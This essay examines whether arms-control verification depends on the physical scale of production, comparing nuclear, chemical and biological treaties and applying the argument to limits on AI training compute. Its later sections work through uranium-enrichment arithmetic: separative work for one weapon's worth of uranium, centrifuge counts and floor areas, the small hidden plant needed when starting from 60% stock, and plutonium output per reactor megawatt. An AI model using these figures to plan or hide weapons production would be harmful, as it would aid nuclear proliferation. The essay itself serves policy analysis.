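# Scale and the verifiability of arms control, from fissile material, chemical precursors and pathogens to AI training

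## Verification and the three weapons treaties

Arms-control agreements limit or forbid weapons or the materials that go into them. A state that complies gives something up, so it will want to know whether the other parties are complying too. Verification means collecting and judging evidence of whether they are. States have built permanent organisations to do this for some weapons but almost nothing for others.

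Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons fall on both sides of that line. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected chemical sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* puts its budget at €80.5 million. Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026) counts 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors.

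One common explanation is the physical scale of production. The other parties to a treaty care about a militarily significant quantity, the smallest amount of a forbidden item that would change their security. According to this explanation, a state can reach that quantity for a nuclear bomb or a chemical arsenal only with large plants or industrial supplies, which outsiders can notice, while a modest building might be enough for a pathogen. If the explanation is right, it should apply to other technologies too. People who want international agreements on artificial intelligence have begun to rely on it, because training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips.

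### What an inspectorate has to do

Inspectors begin with what a state reports about itself. The sites it lists are called declared facilities, and checking them resembles an audit. An IAEA overview describes the routine for nuclear material. The state reports how much it holds and where. Inspectors compare those reports with the plant's operating records, verify the stock, and take environmental samples. Between visits, cameras and tamper-proof seals show whether anyone has moved anything. Inspectors also compare the building with its design documents during construction, operation and decommissioning, to check that no alteration would allow unreported work.

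All of this can go well while a second, undeclared plant runs somewhere else. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, although every weapons programme that the system missed was discovered or given up before it had produced a weapon. The Iraqi case led governments to strengthen the rules, mainly through the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement. The protocol requires the state to report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and on its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It also lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site and take samples well away from declared locations.

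Inspectors still tend to need outside help to find a secret site. Baker describes them working from their own limited information and from voluntary tips by national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, and then visiting the suspect site. Tips sometimes come from other sources. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA carried out inspections.

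The IAEA's conclusions suggest how hard it is to establish that something does not exist. The agency draws its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only when it has satisfied itself about undeclared activities. For 2024 it drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For another 31 states, which had no protocol in force, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use. A year later the figure was still 75, with 63 states under evaluation, according to an EU statement to the agency's board (2026).

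Detection also has to come early enough for others to respond before the violator benefits. The IAEA sets a detection deadline for each type of nuclear material. It also uses a fixed figure, the "significant quantity", for the amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) restated its goal that inspectors detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, the kind most directly usable in a weapon, within a month.

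The agency can meet a deadline of that sort only if its inspectors have access. In 2025, after military attacks on some of Iran's nuclear facilities, inspectors could not get in, so the agency could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared, even though it knew the sites. The EU's statement in June 2026 blamed Iran's "persistent lack of cooperation".

Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those with Additional Protocols. That is encouraging, but probably less so than it sounds, because Baker knows of at most a few serious attempts to cheat under each system, and undetected violations would not be counted.

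### Safeguards are not weapons counts

*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), an essay by nuclear-policy specialists Panda and McKeon for people working on AI verification, distinguishes between two activities that have little in common in practice. Writers who borrow from nuclear history often conflate them.

Safeguards are checks inside a state's civilian economy. Inspectors check that the nuclear material in a country's peaceful reactors and fuel plants stays there. Arms-control verification takes place between states and usually concerns their arsenals, such as whether a party has deployed more missiles than it agreed to or tested a warhead. Panda and McKeon stress that it has no general form. Verification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was extremely intrusive, while verification of the ban on nuclear tests works at a distance, through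 a network of some 300 sensor stations.

The American and Soviet (later Russian) treaties that capped long-range weapons differed in how closely each side checked the other. Baker reports that under some of them, each side simply watched the other's missiles by satellite, and presumably with spies. Under others, the two governments told each other the number, type and location of every weapon the treaty limited, then sent inspectors to check. START I, one of these stricter treaties, also provided for a permanent presence at certain facilities, where Wasil and colleagues describe foreign inspectors on duty around the clock, examining every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. The size of missiles made this easier, because inspectors could let through anything too small to carry one. The later New START treaty dropped the permanent posts and relied on periodic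 inspections and exchanges of data. Russia halted those inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February.

Nuclear material and many chemicals are dual-use, meaning they have both permitted and forbidden applications, whereas a missile on a launcher has no everyday civilian use that an inspector must rule out. Safeguards inspectors must therefore judge what material is for as well as count it. AI chips are also dual-use, and Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI usually take safeguards as their model. However, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States may keep nuclear weapons under the NPT, and the IAEA applies safeguards there only at selected facilities, under voluntary offers. The two countries with the leading AI developers are both in that group, so neither has ever been subject to the full system that AI proposals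 tend to imitate.

Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification in general have been political, both at home and abroad, although the available technology has also limited it. An explanation of the three treaties based on factory size therefore has to allow for political obstacles too.

### What each treaty bans, and who checks

The NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires those states to place all their nuclear material and activities under IAEA safeguards (IAEA, 2015). According to an undated IAEA brochure, the inspectorate has a core group of over 275 people, who spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field. Most inspections need no special trigger and take place on a schedule or at short notice. Others take place when a state files its first report or ships material abroad. The agency may also make a special inspection if it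 considers a state's information inadequate. Where an Additional Protocol is in force, an inconsistency in that information is enough to justify access, generally on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice if inspectors are already visiting the site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and its parties must destroy any they have. Each year they also declare their work with chemicals on three lists, or "schedules", which range from nerve and blister agents, with very few peaceful uses, to substances that industry makes in bulk. The OPCW then picks sites from the declarations for routine inspection. The sample can be small. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that 66 organisations in Britain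 declared large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals in 2025. Inspectors visited three such sites and made two further visits to government facilities at Porton Down. The OPCW's budget provides for 241 industry inspections worldwide in 2027, which the UK government welcomes in its *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* as a return to an earlier level. A party that suspects a violation may also request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. Wasil and colleagues note that such an inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification and that the state concerned cannot refuse it.

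The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, stockpiling and transfer of biological and toxin weapons, but it provides for no inspections. Parties share information voluntarily and meet at review conferences, and a state that suspects another of a violation can consult it. According to Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, the only other recourse is the "ineffective option" of appealing to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

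### The terms from AI

An AI model of the kind that concerns governments is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Developers find useful weights through a training run. The model makes predictions about a huge body of data, software measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats for weeks or months. The arithmetic happens on specialised chips that carry out a great many simple calculations at once. A large run needs thousands of them or more, wired together in one or several data centres, which supply the power and cooling. The finished weights fit in a file, which anyone with access can copy. Using the finished model is called inference. It runs on much the same chips as training, but serving a single copy takes far fewer of them.

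Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each one actually performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days, so a given amount of training compute does not by itself determine the size of the facility. The same is true of uranium enrichment, where a smaller plant can produce the same amount by running longer.

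A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. Baker imagines an agreement among the leading AI countries that would require an independent auditor to approve in advance any training run with certain high-risk characteristics, perhaps including total compute above such a threshold. Researchers and some AI developers now seriously propose limits on large training runs, and each party to such a limit would need a way to check that the others were complying.

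## The argument from scale, premise by premise

The parties to a limit on training runs might be able to check one another by looking for large data centres. The usual argument is that a violation that matters needs a large facility, and that somebody will notice a large facility. This argument combines at least five claims, and each could be false even if the others are true.

1. There is a quantity Q of the forbidden item below which cheating does not matter.
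2. Making Q in a useful time takes a facility above a certain size.
3. A facility of that size gives off signatures, meaning observable traces such as buildings, power use, heat, emissions or purchases.
4. Observers can tell forbidden use of the facility from permitted use.
5. They detect the violation before Q is ready to use, and early enough to respond.

If all five premises hold, the other parties will discover any violation that matters in time to respond. The scale test is whether making Q in a useful time requires a facility large enough to be noticed, so it covers only premises 2 and 3. A technology can pass this test and still be hard to verify, because the parties dispute Q or because the plant also has lawful uses.

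### How much cheating matters

Inspectors cannot find every violation, so a treaty's supporters need some violations to be harmless. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes how American governments have decided which violations matter. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk. The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax. It believed that the Soviet Union might break provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that seeming to tolerate this would harm the United States politically. Its new standard, "effective verification", covered lesser violations too.

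Woolf finds that the two standards looked much alike in practice. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to Reagan, defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate in 1988. He expressed high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States getting some indication of it. This is essentially the same claim as premise 1, although Nitze made it under the stricter standard.

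Q is therefore partly a political choice. According to the foreword to Krass's 1985 book on verification, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. An opponent of a treaty can always set Q so close to zero that no inspectorate could be good enough. Fear has a similar effect. Panda and McKeon note that the graver the possible consequences of a technology, the harder it is for governments to disregard worst cases.

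### How large the plant must be

Premise 2 is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that a plant consists of identical machines working side by side. Let r be the output of one machine per unit of time, and T the time the violator is willing to wait. The number of machines needed, n, is then

n = Q / (r × T)

The same relation applies to an AI training run, where Q is the training compute and the machines are chips. The invented numbers below show how the plant shrinks when any of the three quantities changes by a factor of four.

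| Case | Q (units) | r (units per machine per month) | T (months) | n (machines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12,000 | 1 | 12 | 1,000 |
| A more patient violator | 12,000 | 1 | 48 | 250 |
| Better machines | 12,000 | 4 | 12 | 250 |
| A smaller significant quantity | 3,000 | 1 | 12 | 250 |
| All three changes | 3,000 | 4 | 48 | 16 |

The effects of these changes multiply, so three moderate changes together reduce a plant from 1,000 machines to 16. Inspectors working under a treaty written for the larger plant would be looking for the wrong kind of building.

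The same relation also gives the time a hidden plant would need. If observers would overlook any plant with up to 100 machines, a violator at the starting point who wants to stay hidden must wait 12,000 / (1 × 100) = 120 months, or ten years. Whether premise 2 holds depends on whether ten years is still a "useful time". It would be too long for a government facing a war next spring, but might be acceptable to one that wants a reserve for the next generation.

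Patience helps a violator less than the formula suggests, because a slow plant has to stay secret for longer. Suppose every machine adds the same small amount to the risk of discovery in each month it runs. A thousand machines running for 12 months and a hundred running for 120 months both add up to 12,000 machine-months, so the risk is the same. Waiting reduces the risk only if small plants are disproportionately hard to notice. They probably are, since a modest building that resembles its neighbours attracts little attention. Better machines or a smaller Q are a more serious threat to a treaty because they reduce the number of machine-months needed.

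The formula leaves out several practical factors. Building the plant takes time, which gives observers longer to find it. A violator can also spread the machines over several sites, each smaller than the total implies. And a state may already hold part of Q legally and need to make only the rest. A rapid move from permitted activity to a militarily significant quantity is called breakout, and it can require a much smaller plant, or much less time, than starting from nothing.

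### From a signature to a response

Under premise 3, some trace of the plant has to reach an outsider, but a larger plant does not always leave a larger trace. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that testing the environment for substances that secret nuclear work is likely to emit could significantly improve the chances of locating undeclared sites. Objects as small as nuclear warheads can also have signatures. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, expects special security arrangements wherever a state makes or stores warheads, but still counts them among the hardest objects to find.

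The problem for premise 4 is that a strong signature may not identify its cause. In the early 1960s seismologists could detect underground nuclear tests but could not always tell them from earthquakes. Inspectors could have visited the doubtful sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three such inspections a year while Washington asked for seven, and that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments also had other differences, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

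The wording of a treaty can also decide whether premise 4 holds. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to limit their deployed strategic warheads but never defined which warheads counted. Each side declared its own number, and Woolf points out that neither could confirm the other's. The Biological Weapons Convention has a related difficulty, because it bans agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, assessing compliance often comes down to a judgement of intent.

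Premise 5 adds a deadline, like those the IAEA sets for nuclear material. The size of a plant can give governments time to respond to a violation, but it cannot make them willing to, and timely detection is of little use if nobody acts on it. Woolf reports that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected their government to lack either the military means or the political will to respond to Soviet violations. Some concluded that the treaties were against the national interest however closely the United States monitored compliance. Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

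### Visibility, supply and rarity

Scale differs from the other properties that make a technology easier to control, and the differences matter because a technology can lose any one of these properties and keep the others. Writers often treat scale as interchangeable with the rest.

Size alone does not determine whether a facility is visible from space. A large plant may be underground, or inside a bigger industrial site where it attracts no attention, while satellites can count missile silos and bombers that are far smaller than a factory. Governments can also agree to make weapons easier to tell apart. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required the United States and the Soviet Union to build observable differences into similar weapons that were subject to different limits. Undeclared programmes tend to come to light by means other than satellites. Ifft attributes the discovery of Iraq's secret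 nuclear work to the access that inspectors gained after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iran's to dissidents. The Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production became known through a leak that killed people living nearby.

Another is a concentrated supply chain. If only a few firms make an essential component, the parties to a treaty can track it from the factory onward. Baker sketches such a system for AI, which would keep accounts of cutting-edge chips and try to detect any that go to undeclared locations. These accounts would be useful even if a forbidden training run needed only a small building. They would lose much of their value if a new manufacturer outside the system began making such chips, however large a data centre training required.

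A third premise is that the raw material is rare. Even a bomb programme that needed only a small plant would need uranium ore. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) put great weight on the fact that uranium was the only natural substance able to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. If the energy could have come from clay or iron, they wrote, protection against its misuse would be vastly more difficult. Uranium was fairly widespread, but they understood that rich deposits formed only under special geological conditions, so an international body could survey and control the relevant areas.

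### The history of the argument

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report contains an early and unusually careful version of the argument from scale. It is named after Dean Acheson, who chaired the government committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of consultants who wrote it. The consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had just over seven weeks for the work. They visited Oak Ridge, where the United States enriched uranium, and Los Alamos, where it designed the bomb.

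The consultants began by studying inspection, as most people did at the time, and decided unanimously that it would fail as the main safeguard if nations remained free to run their own plants. Much of the work towards a reactor is the same as the work towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge motives. By one estimate, guarding a single gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people of every rank as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that talented people would want such a job, or that any country would tolerate the inspectors. They added that inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory whose working principle they have never heard of.

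They proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium and thorium supplies and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to nations. Any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would then be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. This settles premise 4 by law, since an observer would only have to find the plant to establish a violation.

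The consultants relied on scale only with that arrangement in place. They argued that a secret programme large enough to be a threat would involve so vast an effort, and so many separate undertakings that were hard to disguise, that it "should be impossible to hide". Earlier in the report they had been more cautious, allowing that a state might conceal even a vast effort, although measures could reduce the danger. The two passages are compatible if the Authority is the measure they had in mind, in which case they did not believe that size alone would reveal a programme.

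The consultants' argument also contains the other premises. They did not consider an amount of material dangerous if it was small compared with what a weapon needs, or an installation dangerous if it produced material at a correspondingly low rate. They checked whether small amounts could add up, and concluded that even a dozen or more research reactors in one country would pose no real danger. On premise 2, they noted that the Oak Ridge plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power. They thought this would quite probably always be true of such plants, but that it was "not a law of nature". The Authority therefore had to do its own research, so that it would be the first to know if plants could become smaller.

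For premise 5, they wanted danger signals to come early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. They estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one of the safer power reactors might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. They also proposed spreading the Authority's own plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, the others would have similar facilities within their own borders.

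The United States presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the two governments' first important dispute over disarmament was about how controls would relate to the elimination of nuclear weapons, not about the amount of inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later left enrichment plants and reactors in national hands, under inspection, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had called inadequate. This arrangement has worked better than they expected, so far as anyone can tell, but it leaves the problem in premise 4, which their Authority would have removed.

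By the 1990s American analysts were applying similar reasoning to other weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. According to its foreword, control depends on how hard the weapons are to manufacture and how easy the programmes are to detect. These are separate questions, because a weapon that is very difficult to make may still be made in a laboratory that nobody would notice.

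Tucker (1998), in *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, used scale to explain why that treaty's inspection system would not suit the Biological Weapons Convention. The chapter appeared in a volume from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, while negotiators in Geneva were drafting a compliance protocol for the biological treaty. Some governments wanted the protocol to adopt the basic elements of the chemical system. The two treaties are similar in that both ban a class of weapon outright and have to separate forbidden production from ordinary industry.

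Tucker's objection starts from the potency of some biological agents, which do so much harm per unit of weight that a militarily significant quantity is far smaller than for chemical agents and can be made in a much smaller facility. A state could also produce the agent when it wanted it, so inspectors might have no stockpile to find. Chemical production consumes precursors, the chemicals from which an agent is made, in proportion to its output, whereas microbes multiply from a small starting culture. A cap on ingredients would therefore do little to limit biological production. Tucker inferred that the threshold for militarily significant cheating was considerably lower under the biological treaty than under the chemical one. Verification was harder still because defensive and offensive research can be difficult to distinguish, so inspectors would have to assess intent as well as physical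 evidence.

Several of these points concern supply or intent, so Tucker's comparison covers more than the scale test. The chapter still recommends biological verification, through declarations, short-notice visits and challenge inspections. A state that declared a suspicious facility would open it to routine visits, but if it left the facility off the list, it would risk being caught by a challenge inspection. This would deter some cheating regardless of scale, although someone would still need a reason to suspect the undeclared site.

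### Where each technology strains the argument

Uranium enrichment is mainly a problem for premise 2. The consultants were right to warn about the laws of nature. Ifft writes that undeclared plants using centrifuges, which later replaced gaseous diffusion, might be difficult to detect, and that laser enrichment would be even easier to hide. A smaller plant removes the most obvious trace of a bomb program, though the later steps to a bomb leave others.

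For chemical weapons, the argument is stronger on size and weaker on premise 4. Tucker describes a full-scale production site as fairly large, but plants that could make either weapons or civilian products are found throughout a very large worldwide industry. An observer can easily see such a plant without knowing what it is making. For pathogens, premise 2 fails because Q is so small. Premise 3 then has no large facility to apply to, and premise 4 is no easier to satisfy than it is for chemicals.

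AI training partly resembles the nuclear case of 1946. Daley calls data centres and their power sources visible physical infrastructure, which an agreement could require to produce logs of their use. That supports premise 3 and, for as long as the most capable models need very large numbers of chips, premise 2. Premise 1 is weaker, because governments have no agreed figure for the amount of training compute that would threaten them. Baker notes that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for high-risk AI, so any threshold would ideally fall with it. In the formula, Q would fall while better chips raised r.

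Premise 4 is difficult because AI chips are dual-use. Logs could help distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, but Daley warns that each gain in assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that protecting this information leaves more doubt about compliance.

Premise 5 may be the hardest to satisfy. Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computation. One question it raises is whether a violation would be detected soon enough for detection to be useful. If a lead in AI soon fades, the other side can catch up after a late discovery. If the lead lasts, detection has to come before the run ends, because once it ends the violator has a finished model in a file that can be stored without a large facility.

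## Why fissile material needs a large plant

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium, either of which a state has to make in a plant. The later steps leave outsiders much less to find. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, said in a 2018 interview for MIT News' *Explained* that a state with enough material could assemble the device in an office building or "even in a big kitchen". If a weapons programme's size exposes it, that will probably happen while it is still producing fissile material.

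### How much material counts

The IAEA's significant quantities are the closest thing arms control has to an agreed Q. The amounts and conversion times below are from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), and the detection goals are from Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts, assuming it had already prepared and tested everything else.

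| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
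| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran is puzzled that the IAEA allows a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in ten days. Cochran thinks even a month would be far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state. The agency also inspects less often than its goals imply, because it lacks money and member states resist.

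*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) traces the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to a 1967 United Nations document. An IAEA advisory group recommended them ten years later as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency still uses them. They are meant to describe a country's first bomb, and they include material that would be wasted in manufacturing.

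Cochran and Paine wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that wanted the IAEA to cut the amounts about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA's allowance for waste might explain why its own figure is higher. But Cochran and Paine pointed out that American designers were using much less by 1951, and saw no reason to assume a new nuclear state would copy the designs of 1945.

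The IAEA partly agreed. In a newspaper report that Cochran and Paine reprint, its spokesman David Kyd acknowledged that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," Kyd said, and he added that lower figures could easily double the $68 million a year that inspections cost. The agency was more guarded in its formal reply, saying that repeated reviews had found too little reason for a change once costs were considered. Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed the cut, arguing that terrorist groups might not manage with less material than the existing figures. That objection seems weak when the suspect is a state with advanced industry.

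The dispute has hardly changed since. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. The IAEA's figure for low-enriched uranium is also high. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, which is one significant quantity, could be further enriched to yield about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. So the IAEA's Q is partly a budget decision, and a violator could probably build a bomb with less material.

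### The work of enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Enrichment plants pass the uranium through a long series of machines because each one raises the share of uranium-235 only a little.

The separative work unit, or SWU, measures the effort. Suppose that a plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns it into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, which engineers call tails. Let f, p and w be the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the feed it needs is

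F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

and the tails are whatever remains, W = F − P. The separative work is then

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)) and the masses are in kilograms. V is called the value function. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either direction, so the formula measures how much better sorted the uranium is when it leaves the plant than when it arrived.

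One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is 27.78 kg of uranium at 90%. Take natural uranium at 0.711% as the feed, and let the plant stop when its tails are down to 0.3%:

F = 27.78 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,063 kg

W ≈ 6,035 kg

SWU ≈ 27.78 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,063 × 4.869 ≈ 5,400

The state therefore needs about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 SWU, though to some extent it can use more of one and less of the other. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives the example of a plant that leaves 0.35% uranium-235 in its tails and gets 4 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from each tonne of feed. At that rate a significant quantity takes nearly 7 tonnes of feed but only about 5,000 SWU, so a state with plenty of uranium can get by with a slightly smaller plant.

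### From separative work to floor space

In the relation n = Q / (r × T), Q is 5,400 SWU and r is the work one machine does in a year. Early plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Modern plants use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin the gas at very high speed.

Cochran quotes an estimate by Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer, for the P2, a Pakistani centrifuge based on an early European design. Each P2 does about 5 SWU a year and takes up a quarter of a square metre. Miller's example plant does 5,000 SWU a year, covers about 500 square metres and draws less than 100 kilowatts. Producing one significant quantity a year takes a slightly larger plant, with 1,080 machines and an area of some 540 square metres, not much more than a basketball court.

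The result depends heavily on the machine. If each centrifuge produced 1 SWU a year, the state would need 5,400 of them, which would occupy about 2,700 square metres at the same spacing. Output rises with a centrifuge's length and steeply with its speed, and the latest commercial machines are several times as long as the P2. If a modern machine produced, for illustration, 50 SWU a year, the state would need 108. The floor area would shrink proportionally less than the number of machines, because larger machines need more room.

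The consultants of 1946 had in mind a building like the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), describes that plant as 44 acres under a single roof, with about 12,000 workers at its peak and nearly three times the electricity consumption of Detroit. Kemp writes that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and ran on one diesel generator. Kemp put the price in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

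This comparison is a little unfair because the Oak Ridge plant was built to supply an arsenal, but output does not explain the whole difference. A diffusion plant draws roughly 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, while a centrifuge plant draws about 160, which is comparable to a restaurant. A diffusion plant therefore gives off far more heat than a centrifuge plant of the same size.

### Starting from an existing stock

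Those calculations assume that the state starts with natural uranium, but many states legally hold uranium that is already enriched. Enrichment takes the most effort at the beginning, and most of the uranium-238 is removed well before the uranium is suitable for a weapon. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 20% has four, and uranium enriched to 60% has two for every three atoms of uranium-235. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004) estimated that starting with low-enriched reactor fuel would take only a fifth of the effort of starting with natural uranium.

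With feed at 60%, the saving is much larger. Suppose that the plant stops when its tails are at 20%, which wastes some uranium-235 but saves work:

F = 27.78 × (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 48.6 kg

W ≈ 20.8 kg

SWU ≈ 27.78 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081 ≈ 62

That is a little over 1% of the work needed from natural uranium. The table converts the work into a number of P2 centrifuges, and also shows the plant size implied by Cochran and Paine's lower figure of 3 kg of uranium-235.

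| Starting point | Separative work (SWU) | P2 machines to finish in a year | P2 machines to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235 | 5,400 | 1,080 | 13,000 |
| Natural uranium, 3 kg of uranium-235 | 650 | 130 | 1,560 |
| Uranium at 60%, 25 kg of uranium-235 | 62 | 12 | 150 |

The smallest numbers are theoretical minimums. A dozen centrifuges would be too few to form a working series, and a real plant would lose time starting up. Even so, 150 machines could fit in less than 100 square metres and finish enriching the feed within the month that the IAEA allows for detecting its loss.

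Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 60% in April 2021 and had 10 kg by the end of that August, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). The institute counts about 40 kg of uranium at 60% as one significant quantity, even without further enrichment. Iran's stock later grew well beyond 40 kg, and inspectors have been unable to confirm where it is since June 2025.

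A hidden plant of this kind still depends on a much larger one to produce the 60% uranium first. Iran produced its 60% uranium in declared plants that inspectors visited. Premise 2 is therefore much more likely to hold for a state that starts with nothing than for one that has already done most of the enrichment openly. If an agreement limits how much enriched uranium a state may hold and how highly enriched it may be, the state would still need a large secret plant.

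### Plutonium and the heat of a reactor

Plutonium occurs in nature only in trace amounts. A state makes it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then chemically separating the plutonium from the used fuel. This separation is called reprocessing (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021).

The reactor is hard to shrink because plutonium and heat come from the same process. As a rule of thumb, a reactor that runs on natural uranium makes a little under one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. To make 8 kg, it must produce roughly 9,000 megawatt-days of heat, which takes a year at 25 megawatts. Miller's centrifuge plant would draw less than a two-hundredth of that power as electricity. Making the plutonium over a longer period would lower the power the reactor needs, but it would still produce the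 same total heat.

Kemp considers plutonium production easier to detect than enrichment. Governments can use infrared satellites to look for waste heat leaving a building or entering a river, and they already monitor the radioactive xenon and krypton that reactors and reprocessing release. A determined state could suppress some of these signs, though Kemp says hiding the heat is not simple.

The plutonium route needs a large plant because of the reactor. Reprocessing takes much less room. Israel hid a reprocessing facility beneath its reactor at Dimona for years, and Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study which concluded that a state could have a small, crude reprocessing plant running four to six months after starting construction.

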